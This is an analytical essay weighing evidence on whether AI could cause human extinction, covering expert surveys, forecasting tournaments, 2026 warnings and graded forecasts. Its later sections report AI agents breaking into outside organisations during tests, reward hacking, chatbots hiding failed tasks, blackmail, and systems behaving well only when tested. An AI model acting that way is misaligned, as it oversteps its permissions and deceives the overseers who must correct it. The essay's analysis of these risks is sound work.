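On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) retells how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had tried to stop the launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers.

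Price, a philosopher, concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to be worth taking seriously. He criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs to be far more certain than someone who wants it investigated.

Like Weitzman's argument about tail risk, this principle concerns when to act and doesn't make the disaster more probable. If a precaution would prevent the disaster, it is worth taking when:

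probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ loss from the disaster

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying the launch would have cost $1 million and that losing the shuttle and its crew amounted to a $3 billion loss. The delay would then have been worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 3,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Only the engineers' estimate was high enough to justify a delay. Yet even at that risk, the shuttle had a 99% chance of returning safely, and five other shuttle flights did so between Boisjoly's written warning and the accident. People who act on warnings of such small risks should expect most of them to be false alarms.

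The Challenger case is poor evidence about how often expert warnings are right. It is a single example, and people remember it because the engineers were right. The engineers were also in a stronger position than anyone warning about AI. They worked on the seals and had seen damage after earlier flights, whereas the AI extinction claim concerns systems that nobody has built. Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear and that major figures in AI are on both sides of the debate.

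Price suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI wiping out humanity: the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he estimates at about one in 10 million flights. He answers an objection like Nordhaus's, that a tiny chance of a large enough disaster could then justify any cost, by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but many of those probabilities come from the same people whose reliability is in question. A listener has to decide how much weight their testimony deserves before comparing the resulting probability with any limit.

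How likely a disaster must be to justify a precaution also depends on what the precaution costs and how well it works. A precaution that removes only a tenth of the risk requires a probability ten times as high as one that costs the same and removes all of it. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, whereas halting AI development would cost far more, might delay useful medicines, and could fail if some countries refused to join. Testing new systems for dangerous abilities costs much less than a halt, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

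## Who is warning about AI, and who disagrees?

Most of the people quoted in the news about AI extinction chose to speak out, so they are a poor sample of those who understand the technology. Surveys are more representative because the organisers can write to everyone who has published at certain conferences, whatever they think about the risk. AI Impacts, an American research group, has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

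### What AI researchers answer in surveys

For the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. They gave the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each of them saw one of three versions of the question, assigned at random:

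| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, with no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and third medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. All three versions of the question also include permanent disempowerment, so the answers are estimates of existential risk and are too high to use for extinction alone.

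AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

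The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. In the fourth survey, the figure was 51% for the three versions of the question combined, and the mean for the general question had risen by only about two percentage points.

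The researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field has no consensus for a layperson to trust. He is right that the researchers don't agree on the size of the risk, but few of them treat it as negligible.

Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply to AI surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey's framing and its links with effective altruism. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%,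 the same as everyone else.

This makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the result, but a milder bias is still possible. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. The 51% in the fourth survey would then correspond to about 34% of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 10%. Bias could also have the opposite effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

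The bigger doubt is whether publishing AI research makes people better at forecasting AI's effects on humanity. In the fourth survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. These are nearly the same event, yet the answers are 56 years apart. AI Impacts calls the answers rough guesses that refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, but they support little else.

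A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary worry. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers about AI that improves itself. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, and 103 people are too few for a precise result.

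People who choose to engage with AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was about 50%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question with a deadline of 2100, and their median was 25%. These groups may have thought harder about the question than the average researcher, but many people in them were there because they were already worried.

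Experts also give high probabilities for harms short of extinction, and these are easy to mistake for estimates of extinction risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which a single hurricane can cause.

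### Experts and superforecasters in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the nuclear forecasts above, to see whether people who disagreed about such risks would converge if they argued for long enough. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate and existential risk answered dozens of questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could win money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

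| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Moving from the superforecasters' figure for extinction to the experts' would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, and the superforecasters evidently heard nothing they thought that strong. Some participants did little work or dropped out, and each side doubted that the other had engaged with its arguments. Agreement was also harder because the most and least worried people made similar forecasts for the next few years, so no upcoming event could prove either side wrong.

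The institute tried again in 2023, paying 22 people to spend eight weeks on AI alone. The eleven worried participants were experts on AI or its risks, and the eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Moving from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

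This time, lack of effort could not explain the gap. Neither could doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive, because both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to react, thought it would be very hard to kill or overpower everyone, and wanted strong evidence for an unprecedented event. The worried participants thought that a system more capable than people, with different aims, would probably get its way.

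The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the two groups by only about one point. The groups disagreed much more about this century than about whether AI is dangerous at all. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe and lasting harm to humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

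In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts that had come due. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI's performance on tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had overestimated progress on some climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

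This result favours the experts on AI, but it barely changes the extinction estimate. For someone who trusted the two groups equally, the average forecast would be 1.7%. If the test results were 2.5 times as likely under the experts' view of AI as under the other group's, that person's trust in the experts would rise from 50% to about 71%, and the weighted average would rise to about 2.3%. Even that is generous to the experts, because predicting a test score is a different skill from predicting whether people will lose control of AI. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the questions that could already be checked and their views on extinction.

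Both groups' forecasts could still be too low, since powerful AI that arrives earlier has more of the century in which to do harm. But the 2023 sceptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, so faster progress does little to weaken their case. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who warn that superhuman AI is imminent. The great majority of the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) fell far short of those warnings.

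### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later reported more than 1,250 signatories.

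The claim about extinction came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to human intentions, agreed that AI could kill everyone and gave a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's sort of figure was not unreasonable. The warnings are less alike than the headlines suggested:

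| Who | Danger | Likelihood given | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who signed the July letter | Progress outruns people's ability to control AI | "A real risk" | No date |
| Jacob Coxon | Everyone dies | It "could" happen | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Everyone dies | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Everyone dies | About 10% | Within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | The very near term |

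Christiano's statement comes from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The title refers to extinction, but a loss of control would not necessarily kill anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's figure correctly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top applies it to "this decade", which shortens his ten-year period to about four years.

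Lists of famous people's estimates have the same fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from below 0.01% to 99.9% and acknowledges that people define doom differently. It lists Christiano's estimate as 46%. In 2023, he gave that figure as the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future soon after building powerful AI, and 20% as the probability that most people would die in that period.

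Hubinger's estimate is extreme even among experts. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, or 27 times the annual rate implied by the tournament experts' 3% by 2100. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called it a personal view and said present models pose little risk. He was concerned because researchers have no plan for controlling superhuman AI. Hinton was even less sure of his number, since he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the interviewer asked Hinton to confirm the 10%, so it probably shouldn't count as a second, independent estimate.

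Other researchers supported Coxon. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, published a paper that month with Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. Senior staff at the companies now also give warnings that once came mostly from outside.

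On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff he was open to slowing down.

### What the dissenters argue

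Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects two steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. He thinks language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't understand the physical world well enough to match human intelligence. He also thinks intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can give machines other aims and build in limits.

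His first point applies to one method of building AI, and he is working on another that he hopes will do better. If he succeeds, only his second point will offer any reassurance. The usual reply to that point is that a machine doesn't have to crave power to be dangerous, since a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The break-in showed that AI can choose harmful means without any wish to rule, but not that a future system would want to overpower everyone.

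The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, worries about AI but doubts that it will cause extinction, because humans are so numerous, scattered and varied that killing all of them would be extremely hard. He expects more harm from unreliable systems that people trust too much and from criminals who misuse them. Someone can therefore agree with Marcus and still want strict regulation.

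Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who class AI with electricity and the internet, argue that an AI system, however capable, gains power only when people connect it to banks, factories or armies. People usually do this slowly, after the system has proved reliable on less important tasks. Organisations can also audit a system, limit its access and shut it down, even if they can't be sure of its goals. This is a better argument than calling AI a tool, because it identifies the point at which people could stop a disaster. But it assumes that companies will keep to these precautions under competitive pressure, and Coxon says they fail to do so.

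Other critics ask how AI would kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims must be falsifiable so they don't become religious arguments. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because every step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, replies that a smarter system could trick people into making and releasing the virus.

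Xing's objection lowers the probability of one route. It is stronger against extinction than against mass death, since a virus would have to reach every isolated group to cause extinction. It doesn't cover routes nobody has thought of, but those who rely on unknown routes still need to answer Khlaaf, because a claim is very hard to test if showing that a route fails can never weaken it.

### Are the warnings a cult or a sales method?

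In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a cult and compared those promoting it to the "Baptists and bootleggers" behind America's ban on alcohol. Baptists backed the ban because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers because they profited from selling it illegally. In his comparison, the bootleggers are company heads who want rules that keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. On the other side of politics, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of salvation and warnings of doom are two forms of the same hype, because both make the software sound more powerful than it is.

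Marketing does not explain the warnings as a whole, because some came from people who had no AI to sell. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had a product. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for two decades without selling any. Coxon gave up his job, reportedly before his shares had vested. He says that executives sound calmer in public than in private, but if they were using the warnings as marketing, they would sound more alarmed in public. His account of private conversations is hard to check.

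The charge of self-interest has more force against company heads, who can gain investors or favourable rules from a warning even if they believe it. The leading company might also welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead. Continuing to build AI doesn't prove that these executives are insincere, because someone who expects rivals to go ahead anyway may think that a careful company should be among the leaders. But that reasoning gives them an interest in estimating the risk as high enough that a cautious company is needed, yet low enough that building AI is still justified. Amodei has put the risk between 10% and 25%.

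Their actions are therefore better evidence than their numbers. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same, which means giving up some secrecy and control. Calling for everyone to slow down together requires giving up much less until someone agrees to it.

Each of the other groups has its own biases:

| Group | Reason to give its view less weight | Reason to give it more weight |
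|---|---|---|
| Employees who signed the July letter | Signing was cheap, and nobody has counted those who declined | They know the systems, and many own shares that gain from fast growth |
| Researchers who resigned | The most worried are the most likely to leave | They gave up pay and influence |
| Safety researchers at AI companies | Many chose the work because they already feared AI | They test the systems for dangerous behaviour |
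| Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys | Most of those invited didn't reply | The organisers invited them without regard to their opinions |
| Superforecasters | Their record covers only short-range questions | They have little to gain from either answer |
| LeCun and Marcus | Both have staked their reputations on the limits of language models, and LeCun is building an alternative | They know the field and give reasons that others can check |
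| Investors and officials who dismiss the warnings | Regulation could reduce their profits or slow a policy of rapid growth | Some know the companies and their motives well |

The resignations are the clearest case of people speaking against their own interests, but they are easy to overvalue. Suppose 2,000 researchers work on advanced AI and 1% of them are convinced that it will kill everyone. If half of those 20 resign and speak out within a year, the public will hear ten sincere, alarming accounts, even though 99% of researchers in the field disagree. Ten resignations would be much stronger evidence if the ten researchers had all seen the same test results and left because of them. Coxon's public case rests mainly on what the companies are trying to build and how fast, which outsiders can assess without trusting him.

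## Have earlier warnings about AI come true?

Nobody can yet test the extinction claim, so the main way to tell a sound warning about AI from a groundless one is to check its intermediate predictions. These are evidence for or against the warning only if people who reject it expected something different. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst, and her colleague thinks it is safe. If she expects a crack to widen every month and he expects no change, a few measurements will strongly favour one of them. Damp patches after heavy rain would favour neither, because both of them expect those.

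The extinction claim depends on three others: that AI will become much more capable, that it will act against its makers' wishes, and that people will fail to correct it before it can overpower them. As of late 2026, there is plenty of evidence about AI's capabilities and some about its misbehaviour. Whether people can correct it in time is much harder to check, and worried researchers and informed sceptics disagree most about this.

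### A public request for false alarms

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. One advocate had seen this accusation many times but never with an example, and in late 2024 asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. None of the replies contained one.

Some criticisms of earlier AI warnings were correct. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for AI models that might pose an existential risk. The lower threshold was 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, although Meta had probably already released a model above that level for anyone to download. The advocate agreed that the threshold was too low, but proposing an over-cautious rule is different from predicting disaster without it. The campaign group StopAI reportedly claimed that every model above the same threshold risked a sudden takeover and extinction,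 demanded that companies delete them all, and later removed the claim from its website. The advocate could not confirm this but found it believable, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf.

The lack of examples proves little. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the advocate's request for them, most of the advocate's followers already agreed, and the advocate alone decided which replies counted. Few predictions had reached their deadlines, either. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. The advocate accepted an earlier deadline, writing that critics can fairly say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035.

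### Predictions that did fail

Critics have better examples of failed predictions about what AI would be able to do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows twelve prominent forecasts. By August 2026 five had come due, and only one was right: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The original wording of the other four was often more cautious than the versions people repeat:

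| Forecaster | Failed prediction | How the forecaster qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | He added that it might take ten |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | "Probably" |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents would join the workforce that year | "May" |
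| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | "I think" |

One success in five is not a base rate for AI warnings, since none of these forecasts was about a catastrophe and the website chose them for attracting attention. But the forecasts show that eminent people in the field often predict dates that are too early, which is a reason to discount the dates they now give for extinction.

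The warnings that critics cite most often were more limited than people remember. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam, though many people recall that it feared for the world. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse, so this was at most a false alarm about a lesser harm. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that spring gave no date either, but it described the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up, a fear that will look mistaken if she does.

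Yudkowsky came closer to a failed extinction prediction in the late 1990s, when he was about twenty. He guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and thought it virtually certain that people would misuse it in ways powerful enough to destroy the planet. The prediction was not about AI, and he has since disowned much of his early writing, but it still fairly counts against his judgment about new technologies.

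### Has AI advanced as fast as the forecasters expected?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, a few months at a time, how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027, and its predictions can be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. They calculated how fast each measure had moved as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The average across categories was about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

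| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13. In July 2026 the forecasters said newer data suggested an overall pace of about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The August figure is higher partly because they had dropped some old predictions, including the coding scores from mid-2025. They also admitted that some predictions had been wrong. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the survey they had picked to measure public attention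 to AI showed no increase.

An outside check was no harsher than the forecasters' own grading, which may have been lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress therefore took about six months, or 83% of the predicted pace, though these were the easiest predictions to verify.

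The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the step that makes the scenario dangerous. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that they had mainly lowered their estimate of this measure's starting level. Their biggest surprise came in November 2026, on the same measure. Four researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast.

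Outsiders can't verify METR's estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also relies on well-defined tests, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He looked at the length of the tasks in OpenAI's own research work that its systems complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had implied. METR and Naam could both be right, because real research is messier than a test. If so, Naam's measure is closer to what *AI 2027* describes.

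Even so, people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate than those who did not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. As in the forecasting tournament, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever those leaders say will arrive in six months will take six to eighteen months.

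Their forecasts of how AI would affect society have been less reliable. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the part up to 2025 could pass for a slightly garbled history. But one of the *AI 2027* forecasters has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than the 2021 scenario predicted. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this prediction wrong because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The atomic scientists' record was also uneven.

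More tests are coming soon. Lifland and his colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a slowdown would leave the forecast untested. In November 2026 Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. If that means 15%, and someone who rejects the warning puts the chance near zero, six months without either event would multiply the odds that Christiano is right rather than the skeptic by only 0.85. Ten such misses in a row would multiply them by about 0.2. Past failures are important to anyone deciding how far to trust the next prediction, although Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they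 are not what is important.

### What does the extinction argument rule out?

Capability forecasts test only part of the warning. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* commented that the forecasters could grade test scores and revenue rigorously, but had no comparable way to grade claims about whether a system's aims match its makers' intentions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more general version of this criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the debate. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI strange aims that nobody can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone while pursuing them.

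Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems, not for proof from a superhuman machine, and they say the book offers no such theory. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would also justify suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people know from long experience that very few co-workers are poisoners, but they have no such experience of what training does to an AI system's aims.

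Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour in existing systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and chatbots that feed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so human faults picked up by the AI explain the cases better than alien drives do. Some readers responded that an AI wouldn't need alien drives to be dangerous, since even a single human with superhuman power could be a disaster. This response keeps the warning but gives up part of the book's theory. It also implies that whether the faults look human or alien is weak evidence about the danger.

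The two sides also disagree about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because evolution changes only genes, while developers use a method that directly adjusts every connection in the network. They compare training to upbringing instead, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. A critic answered that developers only pick a simple measure of success, and a standard rule then makes the adjustments, which may give developers no finer control than genes have over a brain. The argument is unsettled, and better evidence about what goes on inside trained systems would help more than either analogy.

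A more general reply to the charge is that whether a view is falsifiable depends on which rival view it is compared with. If a dog is in a burning room, someone who says the fire will spread makes a testable prediction against anyone who says it will go out, but not against someone who agrees that it will spread and thinks the dog will survive. Yudkowsky's side has likewise gained ground against people who thought powerful AI was many decades away. But it makes few predictions that differ from those of people such as Barnett, who expect powerful AI and think people can keep it safe. If the two views predict the same observations, neither is more testable than the other.

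The charge is therefore fair but applies to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory rules out one outcome, that people build superhuman AI with present methods and survive, but nobody can safely test that prediction. The theory would also become hard to defend if researchers learned to read an AI system's aims directly and kept finding the aims its makers intended, even in situations that training never covered. The optimistic view would become hard to defend if faults kept returning in more capable systems after developers had repaired them, or if systems behaved well only when they recognised a test.

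### Cheating, deception and break-ins

People worried about AI expected several faults that have since appeared. The best documented is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But researchers who had no fear of extinction already knew about it. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to drive forwards and backwards along one straight section. Anyone who had read such papers could have predicted more of the same, so Yudkowsky's side deserves little credit for the prediction.

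*AI 2027* made more specific predictions about behaviour. It said that AI in late 2025 would tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few staged demonstrations, hide evidence that it had failed a task. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, judged most of these behavioural predictions to be on track. The one possible miss it named was the prediction that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this, so it is unclear whether the incident counts as a miss. If it does, the forecasters were wrong because they expected AI to behave better than it did.

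The incidents of 2026 were more serious. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Both companies paused some work while they improved safeguards. OpenAI had already tightened its controls when it reported another unauthorised action in September.

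People who fear extinction say that in these incidents AI systems took forbidden steps towards a goal without being told to, as their argument predicts. They add that the damage grew as the systems became more capable. People who think the faults are correctable point out that the companies were testing hacking skills, so the agents took an assigned task too far rather than inventing their own aim. Humans also noticed, stopped the systems and published what had happened. The September incident is some evidence against this view, because the earlier corrections had not been enough, though OpenAI caught that one too.

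### How far do these results favour extinction?

Invented figures can show why the two readings are so hard to separate:

| Observation | Chance if AI will cause extinction | Chance if AI is faulty but correctable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cheat on tasks | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| They break into outside systems during tests | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Everyday use is mostly safe and becoming safer | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |

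The ratios multiply to about 1.2, which would raise a prior of 1% to 1.2%. If correctable AI would produce such break-ins only 30% of the time, the combined ratio is 2.3 and the probability rises to 2.3%. Even that may be too high, because cheating and break-ins probably have a common cause and so are not fully independent. The same observations are much stronger evidence against the idea that AI does only what people ask. If AI of that kind would cheat 10% of the time, the cheating alone gives a ratio of 9.5 against the idea.

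The ratio stays close to 1 because the two views differ mainly about something that has not happened yet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to just switch off but could not take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. They note that language models have become far more obedient since the first GPT, through repeated repairs and without any grand solution.

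They are right that a long middle stage would help, but only if faults are visible during it. A system that could detect when people were testing it might pass every test and misbehave later, and its makers would have learned the wrong lesson from their earlier repairs. If METR is right that AI is already accelerating its own development, the middle stage will be shorter, which somewhat strengthens the extinction claim even if every fault can be corrected in principle.

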